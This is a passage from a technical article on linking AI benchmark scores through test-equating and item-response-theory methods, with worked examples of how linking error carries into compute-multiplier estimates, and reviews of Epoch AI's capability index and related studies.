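|---|---|---|
| Average over random questions | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Item response theory | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.1 | 12.1 |
| Random average with a statistical correction | 2.3 | 2.8 |

Item response theory was clearly better than simple averaging for similar models and slightly worse for stronger ones. Regression failed badly on the stronger models. The comparison didn't include fixed-parameter calibration, which might not fail in the same way. But it shows that a method's success on similar models is weak evidence that it will work on stronger ones, and compute claims are often about models that outperform every reference model. On GPQA Diamond's reference curve, an error of 3.7 points corresponds to a factor of 2 in compute.

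Linking can be even harder when the new model has not answered any of the old benchmark's questions. The conversion then depends entirely on how other models' scores on the two benchmarks relate.

### Removing anchors that don't fit

Test makers expect some anchors to go wrong, and they often remove the worst ones before estimating the final link, a step called purification. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, describe how they do this for the Duolingo English Test, whose question bank changes constantly. They analyze each quarter's data separately, with tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test takers, then put the quarters on one scale.

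The procedure starts with a provisional link that matches the mean and standard deviation of the anchors' estimated difficulties across the two quarters. Each round then removes the 10% of anchors that fit the link worst and re-estimates it, for at most five rounds.

Suppose nine of ten anchors look 0.5 logits easier for the new models than for the old ones, and the tenth, which leaked, looks 2.5 logits easier. The average shift is 0.7 logits, so the provisional link adds 0.7 logits to the new models' estimated ability. The leaked question is 1.8 logits from that average, while each of the others is 0.2 from it. Removing the leaked question lowers the shift to 0.5 logits. On our example curve, including it had inflated the new models' estimated compute level by a factor of 1.4.

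But a bad fit doesn't show why a question behaves differently. Say 70 of 100 anchors test factual knowledge, on which the new models have gained 0.5 logits, and 30 test mathematics, on which they have gained 1.5. The average gain is 0.8. The mathematics questions fit worst, so a rule that drops the worst-fitting tenth of the remaining anchors each round will remove all 30 within four rounds. The estimated gain falls to 0.5, which understates the new models' compute level by a factor of 1.6. If the gain in mathematics came from reasoning training, purification would have removed much of the effect the analyst wanted to measure.

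A rule that drops the worst-fitting tenth of the anchor questions in each round also removes questions when nothing is wrong with them, and five rounds can remove 41% of the anchors. Jewsbury and colleagues compared their complete procedure with a single analysis of all the data, and the two sets of difficulty estimates had a correlation of 0.998. This is good evidence for the whole procedure, but it doesn't isolate the effect of purification.

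After purification, they estimate the final link with a robust method, which gives large misfits less influence than ordinary least squares does. They argue that such a link needs the anchors to hold steady only as a group, since a few can become easier and others harder. Carrying each question's properties forward from one period to the next requires every question to hold steady. Fixed-parameter calibration relies on this stronger assumption, so one leaked anchor can distort the scale for every benchmark added later.

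An analyst should look for a cause before removing an anchor. A leak, a wrong answer key or a change in the judge justifies removal, but a real improvement in one subject does not. If only some families of models show that improvement, the analyst should run the tests of differential item functioning used to compare groups.

### Planning a link to a replacement benchmark

Suppose a 500-question benchmark has a good reference curve, and a harder benchmark of the same size has replaced it. The first step is to run the technique's model on the old benchmark. If the model scores 80%, and does about as well on newly written questions of the same kind and difficulty, the analyst can read the multiplier off the old curve without linking the two benchmarks.

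If it scores 97%, the next option is to run the old reference models on the replacement. If enough of them are still available, their scores give a new reference curve directly. This also avoids a link, and it requires more testing but no training.

Evaluators need to link the two benchmarks when too few of the reference models are still available to draw a new curve. The remaining reference models can serve as anchors, along with any other models that evaluators can run on both benchmarks. Good anchors score roughly 20% to 90% on each benchmark, are spread across that range and come from several developers. On multiple-choice tests, they should also score well above the guessing rate. A few should be as close as possible in ability to the model that uses the technique. Evaluators should test all the anchors on both benchmarks under the same conditions. The number of anchors they need depends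 on the precision they want and how closely the two sets of scores agree.

If hardly any old models are still available but their answers are, the anchors have to be questions. Moses cites a long-standing rule of using at least 20 questions or 20% of the test, which here means 100 old questions. The analyst should draw them proportionally from every subject and difficulty level, leaving out those that nearly all the new models get right. Evaluators should give them to the new models in the same format and under the same conditions as they were given to the old models. If the old questions have been public for years, some have probably leaked into training data, so it is worth comparing the new models' scores on them with their scores on fresh equivalents.

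Before seeing the technique's converted score, the analyst should write down the rule for removing anchors. The analyst should then report the multiplier N with and without the removed anchors. If removing a few questions changes N from 3 to 6, the anchors can't support a precise claim.

When shared models link the two benchmarks, an easy final check is to hold out the newest anchor models, estimate the link from the rest, and predict the held-out models' scores on the old benchmark. The typical prediction error, converted to compute, shows the smallest multiplier the link can detect.

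## Calculating the link and carrying its error into the multiplier

With the anchors chosen and tested, calculating a link takes a few lines of arithmetic. Working out how wrong it could be, and what that does to N, takes longer. Suppose six anchor models have taken both an old benchmark and its replacement:

| Anchor model | New test | Old test | Old minus new, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 37% | 1.20 |
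| B | 25% | 28% | 0.15 |
| C | 35% | 71% | 1.51 |
| D | 50% | 60% | 0.41 |
| E | 65% | 90% | 1.58 |
| F | 75% | 84% | 0.56 |
| Average | 44.2% | 61.7% | 0.90 |

A model trained with a new technique scores 62% on the new test, but the reference curve exists only for the old test. Let x be a score on the new test, y the matching score on the old test, and μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of the anchors' scores.

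### Linking through shared models

Mean equating assumes that one test is easier than the other by the same number of points everywhere:

y = x + μ_Y − μ_X

The anchors average 17.5 points more on the old test, so 62% becomes 79.5%.

Linear equating, with the same formula as before, lets the gap grow or shrink steadily along the scale:

y = μ_Y + (σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X)

The standard deviations are 25.0 points on the old test and 23.3 on the new one, so 62% becomes 80.8%.

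Equipercentile equating allows a curve of any shape. If F(x) is the share of test takers who score x or less on the new test and G(y) is the same for the old one, then

y = G⁻¹(F(x))

With six models, this means pairing the scores on the two tests by rank, from best to worst. A score of 50% on the new test then matches 71% on the other, 65% matches 84%, and interpolation puts 62% at 81.4%. Each segment of the curve is based on only two models, and the curve ends at 75% on the new test.

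The first two methods can produce impossible scores. If the technique's model had scored 85% on the new test, mean equating would give it 102.5% on the old one and linear equating 105.5%. The simplest remedy is to do the same arithmetic in logits. The average difference there is 0.90, so the link is

logit(y) = 0.9 + logit(x)

This multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.5 at every score, turning 62% into 80.1% and 85% into 93%. Linear equating in logits, with a slope of 1.15, turns 62% into 81.8%.

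A more flexible method has more to estimate, so it also picks up more of the accidents in the data. Albano (2016), in *equate Package Vignette*, demonstrates this on a 36-question exam, drawing repeated samples of 100 test takers per form and comparing the resulting links with one based on the full data. Chained equipercentile equating had a small average bias, 0.15 points, but the largest standard error, 0.96. The total error, √(bias² + SE²), was also about 0.96 points. Leaving the scores unadjusted gave an error of only 0.71. The best method, at 0.41, was a version of circle-arc equating, which fixes both ends of the scale, estimates one point in the middle and draws an arc through the three. (The full-data link also came from chained equipercentile equating, so the comparison flatters that method's bias.)

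Six models are a much smaller sample than 100 test takers. A shift in logits is a sensible starting point because it has only one number to estimate, and an analyst can add a slope if a shift alone clearly fits the anchors poorly. Moses also cites a rule that two tests should correlate at 0.866 or more before anyone aligns their scales. At that correlation, knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other. The correlation across the six anchors is 0.87 in logits, barely above the threshold.

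### Linking through shared questions

In the earlier example of old and new models that shared only anchor questions, the old models averaged 60% on the old benchmark and 50% on the anchor, and the new models averaged 70% on the anchor. To estimate how the new models would do on the old benchmark, the linear methods multiply the 20-point gap on the anchor by a factor γ and add the result to 60%. The methods differ in the value of γ. The old models' scores have a standard deviation of σ_V = 12 points on the anchor and σ_Y = 15 points on the old benchmark, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is ρ = 0.9.

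| Method | γ | Main assumption | New models' average on the old benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker | ρσ_Y/σ_V | The regression of test scores on anchor scores is the same in both groups | 82.5% |
| Chained linear | σ_Y/σ_V | Each of the two links holds in the other group | 85% |
| Levine | σ_Y/(ρσ_V) | Without chance errors, the anchor and the test would correlate perfectly, with the same relation in both groups | 87.8% |

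Tucker's method is the linear form of poststratification. It treats part of the new models' lead on the anchor as luck, just as a regression would for a single model with an unusually high score. But luck mostly averages out over a group, so when the new models really are better, the method underestimates their lead. Levine's method corrects for this, but it overcorrects if the correlation is below 1 because the anchor tests something slightly different from the test. On our example curve, the two methods' estimates differ by a factor of 1.9 in compute.

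The Tucker and Levine methods first estimate the mean and standard deviation that each test would have in one combined group. They then convert a score by applying the linear formula once, whereas chaining applies it twice.

Links can run through other benchmarks too. If some models took benchmarks A and B, others A and C, and others B and C, then A can be linked to B directly or through C, and the two results will rarely agree exactly. Benton's *Simultaneous linear equating for scenarios with optional test versions* solves for all the adjustments at once, so that, once adjusted, scores on each test have the same average as scores on the tests taken alongside it. In an example with four simulated tests, only ten students took both A and D, and they did 1.8 points worse on D. Using every route, the method put the difference at 2.26 points. The full version also matches the spread of scores.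 It needs only a table of averages, standard deviations and counts for each pair of tests, which suits public benchmark data.

### Linking through item response theory

Suppose an analyst fits the two-parameter IRT model to the old models' answers and then, separately, to the new models' answers. Each anchor question now has two estimates of its difficulty b and discrimination a, on scales with different zeros and units. If the model holds, two constants connect the scales:

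θ_old = Aθ_new + B,  b_old = Ab_new + B,  a_old = a_new/A

The mean-sigma method finds the constants from the anchors' difficulties:

A = σ(b_old)/σ(b_new),  B = μ(b_old) − Aμ(b_new)

Suppose three anchor questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and −2, −1.2 and −0.4 on the new one, where they look easier because the new models are better. The standard deviations are 1 and 0.8 and the means are 0 and −1.2, so A is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 and B is 0 − 1.25 × (−1.2) = 1.5. A new model with an ability of 0.4 on the new scale has an ability of 1.25 × 0.4 + 1.5 = 2 on the old one. Its expected score on the old benchmark is the average chance of success at that ability across all the old questions. If the old benchmark had only these three questions, each with a discrimination of 1, the expected score would be 85%.

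Mean-sigma takes every difficulty estimate at face value. That is risky with strong models. If all but one of them answer a question correctly, its estimated difficulty could be −4 or −7 depending on that one failure, and a single such value can distort σ(b_new). The Stocking-Lord method avoids most of this problem by comparing expected scores. It picks the A and B that minimize

Σ_θ [Σ_j P_j(θ; a_old, b_old) − Σ_j P_j(θ; a_new/A, Ab_new + B)]²

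where j runs over the anchor questions and θ over a range of abilities. A question with a difficulty of −4 or −7 adds nearly 1 to the expected score of any decent model in either case, so it hardly affects the result. A close relative, the Haebara method, squares the differences question by question before adding them up.

Joint (or concurrent) calibration skips the conversion by fitting one model to everyone's answers, with a single difficulty and discrimination for each anchor question.

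All these methods assume that the IRT model fits, and they need many test takers. Benton notes that researchers often recommend at least 500 per test version for any model more complex than the Rasch model. A developer with six anchor models has too few test takers to use these methods, but forecasters with public results for hundreds of models are closer to having enough.

### Cambridge's comparison of 69 methods

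Researchers who propose an equating method usually compare it with a few others on one or two data sets. Benton and Carroll (2025) compared 69 methods on 1,000 real exams in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*. They drew the exams at random from more than 2,500 that two Cambridge exam boards had run, each exam with at least 5,000 candidates.

They split each exam into two overlapping forms, with the shared questions as the anchor. Every candidate had answered both forms, so equipercentile equating on the full data gave a nearly exact link to treat as the truth. They then drew samples of 50 to 2,000 candidates per form, hid each sample's answers to the other form, and checked how close each method came to that link. They also varied the anchor's length, from 18% to 40% of a form, and the difference in ability between the groups, for a total of 60 scenarios.

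With anchors of 25%, the most accurate methods had these average errors, as a percentage of the maximum mark:

| Candidates per form | Groups equally able | Groups 0.4 standard deviations apart | Groups 0.8 standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.08 (odds-transform) | 2.55 (odds-transform) | 2.86 (Rasch) |
| 100 | 1.65 (odds-transform) | 2.07 (Rasch) | 2.47 (Rasch) |
| 500 | 0.87 (smoothed equipercentile) | 1.18 (IRT with discrimination) | 1.73 (IRT with discrimination) |
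| 2,000 | 0.44 (smoothed equipercentile) | 0.81 (IRT with discrimination) | 1.40 (IRT with discrimination) |

"Rasch" here is a version of the Rasch model for questions worth several marks, fitted to both forms jointly. Benton and Carroll devised odds-transform equating for the study. Like circle-arc equating, it links zero to zero, full marks to full marks and average to average, and the converted score always rises with the original one. A shift in logits can do all of this too, which is some support for using one when there are few models.

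The runners-up were often within 0.1 points of the winner, so the exact ranking matters little, but the results do show which methods to avoid. Of the 69 methods, 47 did worse than one particular other method in all 60 scenarios. These included unsmoothed equipercentile equating and every form of mean equating on raw scores. Leaving the scores unadjusted did worse than 38 other methods in every scenario. Joint calibration generally beat separate calibrations, and Stocking-Lord beat Haebara for the more complex IRT models, though those models sometimes failed badly with 50 or 100 candidates. Benton and Carroll suggest the jointly fitted Rasch model as a reasonable default.

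Larger samples didn't remove bias. With the shortest anchor and the largest difference between groups, unsmoothed poststratification had a median error of 8.1% with 50 candidates per form and 6.5% with 2,000. When the groups were equally able, the same increase in sample size reduced the error from 3.5% to 0.5%. With large group differences, Tucker and chained methods underestimated the difficulty of the form that the stronger group took, while Levine and IRT methods had much less bias.

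For AI, this would mean underestimating the new benchmark's difficulty and so getting too small a multiplier. An analyst who uses chaining between distant generations of models should also calculate the Levine link and see how much N changes.

The study offers guidance for AI but did not test it. Its smallest samples had 50 candidates per form, and its groups differed on average by at most 0.8 standard deviations, whereas the old and new models in the example above are nearly two standard deviations apart on the anchor. None of the exams was purely multiple choice. Both forms came from the same exam, taken on the same day under the same rules, so the errors don't include the effects of differences in content or conditions. Even so, an error of 2.9 points at a score of 80% would correspond to a factor of about 1.3 in compute on our example curve.

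### Costa's audit of two AI links

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) asked whether public data can support the usual forecasts of AI progress. Costa audited 62 AI systems, and only seven had both a training compute estimate and a time horizon from METR (the length of task a model completes half the time). Nineteen of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate.

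Costa also examined two links between successive tests, fitting

g(new score) = α + β g(old score)

where g is the scale, for instance logits. If β is 1, the new test is harder or easier by a constant amount on that scale. Any other value means that it also stretches or compresses differences between models.

The first link was between two versions of METR's time horizon. METR says version 1.1 uses the same method as version 1.0 with more tasks. Seven models had results on both. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of version 1.1 against version 1.0 was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. A model that gained one doubling on the old version therefore gained about 1.2 doublings on the new one.

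This matters for anyone who joins the two series. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that horizons have doubled every 165 days since 2023 on the old version and every 131 days on the new one. A slope of 1.206 alone would shorten 165 days to 137, so most of the apparent acceleration could come from the change of scale.

The second link was between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, based on six models. Its slope depended heavily on the scale:

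| Scale | Slope |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 (95% interval 0.793 to 1.159) |
| Normal scale | 1.043 |
| Raw score | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 |

These slopes are consistent with each other. Suppose the new test is exactly one logit harder for every model. Two models that score 70% and 90% on the old test would score 46% and 77% on the new one, so the gap between them grows from 20 points to 31. The slope between them is 1 in logits, 1.5 in raw points and 2.0 in the logarithms of the scores. A slope of 1.3 in raw scores may therefore just result from the old test's ceiling.

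A slope near 1 in logits is also weaker evidence than it looks. Costa calculated that, for both links, the true slope would have to differ from 1 by about 0.25 for a study of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 10% difference would take 31 models for the METR link and 23 for the MMLU link, if they were as noisy and as spread out as the present ones. Choosing models with a wider range of scores would reduce those numbers a lot, because doubling the spread improves the precision of the slope as much as quadrupling the number of models.

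An undetected slope error matters more the further the technique's model is from the anchors' average, and it has no effect at the average itself. If the slope is off by 0.25, the estimate for a model two logits from the average is off by 0.5 logits, which is a factor of 2.2 in compute on our example curve.

Costa acknowledges that the models are a hand-picked sample. MMLU-Pro changed the content, the number of answer options and the amount of reasoning required, so Costa calls that comparison a stress test of linking assumptions rather than an equating study. Costa also notes that the regressions treat the old scores as exact. Errors in those scores pull the estimated slope towards zero, so the true METR slope could be above 1.206. Costa recommends methods that allow for errors in both scores.

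### One claim from start to finish

To return to the six anchors, suppose the reference curve on the old test is

logit(y) = 1.5(log₁₀C − 24)

and the technique's model, which scored 62% on the new test, took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Calculating N takes four steps:

1. The logit of 62% is ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49.
2. The link adds 0.9, giving 1.39, which is the logit of about 80%.
3. On the reference curve, log₁₀C* = 24 + 1.39/1.5 = 24.93.
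4. N is 10^(24.93 − 24), or about 8.4.

The 0.9 is an average of six differences that range from 0.15 to 1.58, with a standard deviation of 0.61. Its standard error is 0.61/√6, or 0.25. Dividing by 1.5 gives a standard error of 0.167 in log₁₀N, and 1.96 times that is equivalent to a factor of 2.1 in either direction. This error alone gives a 95% interval for N of about 4 to 18. Strictly, because the standard error is estimated from only six models, we should use 2.57 instead of 1.96, which widens the interval to about 3 to 23.

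The slope is uncertain too. If it is 1.2 and the line passes through the anchors' averages, N rises to about 10.8. If the intercept stays at 0.9 instead, the old-test logit is 0.9 + 1.2 × 0.49 = 1.49, and N is about 9.8. However, that line crosses the original one at 50% on the new test, and these anchors average less than 50%.

The choice of method makes a difference of similar size:

| Link | Matching score on the old test | N |
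|---|---|---|
| Mean, raw scores | 79.5% | 8.0 |
| Mean, logits | 80.1% | 8.4 |
| Linear, raw scores | 80.8% | 9.1 |
| Equipercentile | 81.4% | 9.6 |
| Linear, logits | 81.8% | 10.1 |

The agreement is fairly close because 62% is well inside the range of the anchors. At 85% on the new test, which is higher than all six anchors, the two logit methods would give multipliers of 57 and 90, and the raw-score methods would give none.

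The interval of 4 to 18 applies if N is the compute that the reference recipe would need to score 62% on the new test, because the link then has to be right only for reference models on average. A claim that the technique's model would do as well on the old test as a reference model with 8.4 times the compute is much less certain, because individual models differ from the link by 0.61 logits. Allowing for this, the model's old-test score could be anywhere from about 53% to 94%, and N from 1.2 to 61, so checking the claim requires running the model on the old test.

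### Adding up the errors

For the first kind of claim, the remaining errors come from the slope, the questions and the reference curve. If they are independent, their squares add:

SE(log₁₀N)² = (SE_shift² + d² × SE_slope² + SE_score²)/1.5² + SE_curve²

SE_shift is the error in the average difference between the tests, SE_score is the sampling error of the technique's score in logits, and d is the distance in logits between that score and the anchors' average on the new test, here 0.78. The last term is the error in log₁₀C from fitting the reference curve.

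| Source of error | How to estimate it | Standard error of log₁₀N |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between the tests | Scatter of the six anchors | 0.17 |
| Slope of the link | A regression on the anchors, which gives a standard error of 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Question sampling | 62% on 500 questions, or 0.09 logits | 0.06 |
| Reference curve | The fit to the reference models (assumed here) | 0.10 |
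| Total | Square root of the sum of squares | 0.25 |

The total gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.7 to 26. Near a floor or ceiling, the question-sampling and curve errors would be much larger.

The formula fails if the errors are related, such as when the same models serve as anchors and as points on the reference curve. An analyst can then use a bootstrap, drawing models and questions at random with replacement and recalculating the curve, the link and N each time. The range that covers the middle 95% of the N values is the error range. The analyst should draw related models together, as one family. Albano recommends at least 100 repetitions, and 500 to 1,000 for stable results. Standard exam software usually resamples only the test takers and keeps the questions fixed, so it leaves out part of the error. With six anchors, even a careful bootstrap gives only a rough estimate of the error.

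Resampling does not capture the uncertainty from the choice of statistical model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in its regularization, a setting that restrains extreme estimates when data are thin. Fixing it cut the estimated time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. METR says its results are becoming more sensitive to such choices as its tasks saturate. At best, an analyst can repeat the calculation with every reasonable link and curve and publish the range, as in the table of five links above.

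Errors also build up when a benchmark is several replacements away from the reference curve. Three links in a row, each with a standard error of 0.25 logits, have a combined standard error of 0.43, so the margin on N grows from a factor of 2.1 for one link to 3.7 for all three. Exam boards limit this buildup by linking each new form to several old ones. According to Moses, the SAT used four old forms for each new one from 1994 to 2016. Benchmark makers could run a stored set of open-weight models on every edition, which would link each edition directly to the first.

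An error budget also shows where more testing would help. In the worked case, doubling the new test to 1,000 questions would barely change the interval for N. Using 24 anchors instead of six, with the same scatter and spread, would narrow it from 2.7–26 to about 4–18.

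## Building one capability scale from many benchmarks

Linking benchmarks in pairs is awkward for measuring a trend over several years, because each benchmark separates models for only part of that time and every extra link adds error. The alternative is to estimate the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark in a single fit. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind did this with public scores, then used the result to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. The scale is fairly stable, but converting it into compute also requires an estimate of how fast capability rises with training compute, which is much less certain.

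### Fitting 179 models and 38 benchmarks together

Ho and colleagues assume that every score follows

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter model from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single test question. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

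The data are 1,324 scores from Epoch AI's collection. A full table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks would have 6,802 cells, so about four fifths are empty, but the fit can still place the models on one scale. For example, suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the old one has a difficulty of 0. A model that scores 73% on the old benchmark has a capability of 1. If the same model scores 27% on the new benchmark, the new benchmark's difficulty must be 2. A later model that was tested only on the new benchmark and scored 50% therefore has a capability of 2, and should score about 88% on the old one.

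The real fit chooses all 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Two of these 255 numbers are arbitrary, because an IRT scale has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) 2.65. Fixing a different benchmark instead changed the estimates very little.

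The common scale depends on models that were tested on more than one benchmark. If one group of benchmarks had no models in common with the rest, an analyst could shift the whole group up or down the scale without changing any prediction. The team therefore dropped every model with three or fewer benchmark scores. The remaining models have about seven scores each, and the average benchmark has scores from 35 models. Relaxing the rule barely changed most estimates, but it gave more models implausibly high or low capabilities. Dropping benchmarks at random also had little effect. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year in the main fit, and by 0.43 to 0.64 in 95% of the fits with benchmarks missing.

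A stable scale can still be wrong. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself but took most from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds for different models. When a model had results under several settings, the team kept the highest. The shape of the curve is also an assumption. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted as well as the sigmoid, and both typically missed the actual scores by 10 percentage points. The two shapes would space models differently near the ends of each benchmark, and we can't tell from the data which spacing is better.

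### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a live version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As of December 2026, it uses the same formula but a different fitting method, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The fit is now Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of one best guess. It fixes the origin by making the difficulties sum to zero, and the unit by making the slopes multiply to one. A final conversion sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because those two scores are fixed, they have no uncertainty, and the 90% interval around any other model's score describes its position relative to them.

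A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included in the index, so near-perfect results on saturated tests aren't enough. The method also allows noise to differ between benchmarks and assumes less of it (in percentage points) for scores near 0% and 100%.

Benchmarks of equal difficulty can be useful over very different ranges. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model has to gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates two similar models better, but it will saturate sooner.

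ProPakistani, a news site, reported in June 2026 that the index ranked 198 models, with Claude Fable 5 first at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro second at 160. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, so a model's score may change even if nobody has retested it. This is the drawback of concurrent calibration mentioned earlier. Anyone who publishes a compute multiplier based on the index should save the version they used.

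Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. As on any IRT scale, the equal spacing comes from the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* treats the index and METR's time horizons as the same picture with a transformed axis. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so linear growth in the index means exponential growth in the time horizon.

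Researchers already use the index to measure gaps between models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in thousands of academic papers with the best model available at the time, and found a median gap of 10.45 points, growing by about 4 points a year. The papers tested weaker models on any scale, but the conclusion that the gap is growing depends on points near 150 being worth the same as points near 130.

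The same caution applies to estimates of acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that growth in frontier capability nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. In simulated data with no acceleration, their detector raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so they recommend using it only to prompt further investigation.

A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* objected that the index leaves out models from before 2023, which makes it hard to judge how well the method will work when today's benchmarks saturate. The research paper partly addresses this by adding about 100 earlier scores. This lowered the yearly growth from 0.55 to 0.42 units, a noticeable change for so few data points.

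### From capability to compute

To bring in compute, Ho and colleagues write

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the amount of capability gained for each unit of log compute, and b covers everything else, mainly better algorithms and data. If two models have the same capability, then k ln F₁ + b₁ = k ln F₂ + b₂, which rearranges to

F₁/F₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/k)

This ratio is a compute multiplier. If a technique raises capability by ΔC without changing the compute, its N is exp(ΔC/k). Choosing WinoGrande as the fixed benchmark doesn't affect N, because changing the unit of capability multiplies ΔC and k by the same factor.

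The team estimated k from model families trained with one recipe at several sizes. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. With that k, they calculated b for the other models and measured how fast b rose among those that set a new capability record. They left out distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's outputs, because the compute of the final training run doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger model.

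The result was a rise of 0.297 in b each year. The central estimate is therefore exp(0.297/0.168) = exp(1.77), or 5.9, which they report as a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed. Their range runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50. Repeating the calculation for each family shows where much of that range comes from:

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute, recalculated | The same, with the rise in b held at 0.297 | Published estimate (95% interval) |
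|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5.3x | 5.2x | 5x (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 3.7x | 4.4x | 4x (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 28x | 12x | 20x (7 to 50) |

(The recalculated 28 differs from the published 20 because k and b are rounded here, and a small change in k matters a lot when k is small.)

A lower k raises the estimate in two ways. First, we divide by k, so lowering it is enough to move the estimate from 4.4 to 12. Second, a lower k attributes less of the gains at the frontier to growing compute and more to b. Together, these effects move the published estimate from 4x to 20x, a factor of five. The whole range from 1 to 50 is a factor of 50, so the choice of family accounts for about two fifths of it on a logarithmic scale. The rest is uncertainty in the trend of b over time.

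The intervals in the table understate the uncertainty because they reflect only the scatter of b around its trend and treat each k as exact. Each k is the slope of a line fitted to four models. If the k for Llama 3.1 were off by 0.02, the 28 would become 17 or 55, even with b unchanged.

Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 gives such a low value. They trust it less than the other two, but found no strong reason to leave it out. They also lacked the data to test whether k is the same at every amount of compute, so they had to assume it is.

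Other methods of calculation give different answers. Fitting one line to all models with known compute, whatever their recipe, gives a k of 0.22 and a yearly fall of only 2.7x. This k is probably too high, because pooling the models counts gains from better methods as gains from compute, as happened with Epoch AI's curve for the o1 estimate. A regression on both compute and release date gives a yearly fall of 20x. Following the models with the highest b at each date, instead of those with the highest capability, gives 9x, with a range of 3 to 40. This method is the closest to the one MIRI used for its estimate of 60x, which is still above the range.

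Comparing individual models directly is worse. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. At that monthly rate, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

All this suggests to me that the compute needed to reach a given benchmark capability has been falling several-fold a year, though we can't tell from the data whether the rate is 3x or 10x.

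The same k can be used to convert points on the live index roughly into compute. The time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability on the Rosetta scale, and it doubled with about every five points on the index, so ten index points equal about 0.38 units. Within a family of models built to one recipe, gaining that much capability takes about nine times the compute if k is 0.168, but 23 times if k is 0.12. Claude Fable 5's one-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro would correspond to about 1.3 times the compute.

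### What benchmark averages leave out

The Rosetta method uses one average score per benchmark because results for individual questions often aren't public. This let it cover far more benchmarks than earlier IRT studies, but it also makes the estimates depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Suppose a model's score on benchmark A implies a capability of 1, and its score on benchmark B implies 2. With equal weights, the estimate is 1.5. If B's makers publish it as two half-length benchmarks, B counts twice and the estimate rises to 1.67, although the model's answers haven't changed. With k at 0.168, that increase corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in compute. With question-level data, splitting a benchmark makes no difference unless the analyst deliberately reweights it.

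With only average scores, an analyst also can't identify and remove questions that leaked or have faulty answer keys. Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers tune their models to particular benchmarks. They fitted capabilities separately to benchmarks that leading developers report and to benchmarks that they don't, and capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but at the central k it would be equivalent to a factor of two in compute, so the test wasn't sensitive enough to rule out tuning that matters.

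A single scale also assumes that one number can describe a model. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, that number explained 81% of the variation. Some of the exceptions were specific to developers, with some companies' models stronger at coding and others' at images. One number may be good enough for comparing general-purpose models, but it is more of a problem for compute claims. A technique rarely improves everything equally, so N depends on which benchmarks are included. Suppose a technique adds 0.6 units of capability on mathematics and nothing elsewhere. If a third of the benchmarks are mathematical, the average gain is about 0.2 units and N is 3.3. If half of them are, the gain is 0.3 and N is 6.

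*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. An analyst could in principle calculate a separate multiplier for each axis. But estimating more axes requires more data, and in four of the ten runs the fit converged on a second solution that placed the human comparison groups differently.

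Very hard benchmarks make the top of the scale uncertain. If the best models have a capability of 2.5 and score 2% on a new test, a slope of 5 and a difficulty of 3.3 would explain that score, but so would a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 4.4. Only results from better models can show which is right. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. If a later model scored 50% on the test and had no other results, its estimated capability would be 3.3 or 4.4 depending on the slope, and at the central k the implied compute would differ by a factor of several hundred or more. In practice, other benchmarks narrow this down, as long as the model has taken some that aren't saturated.

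### Fixing the anchors first

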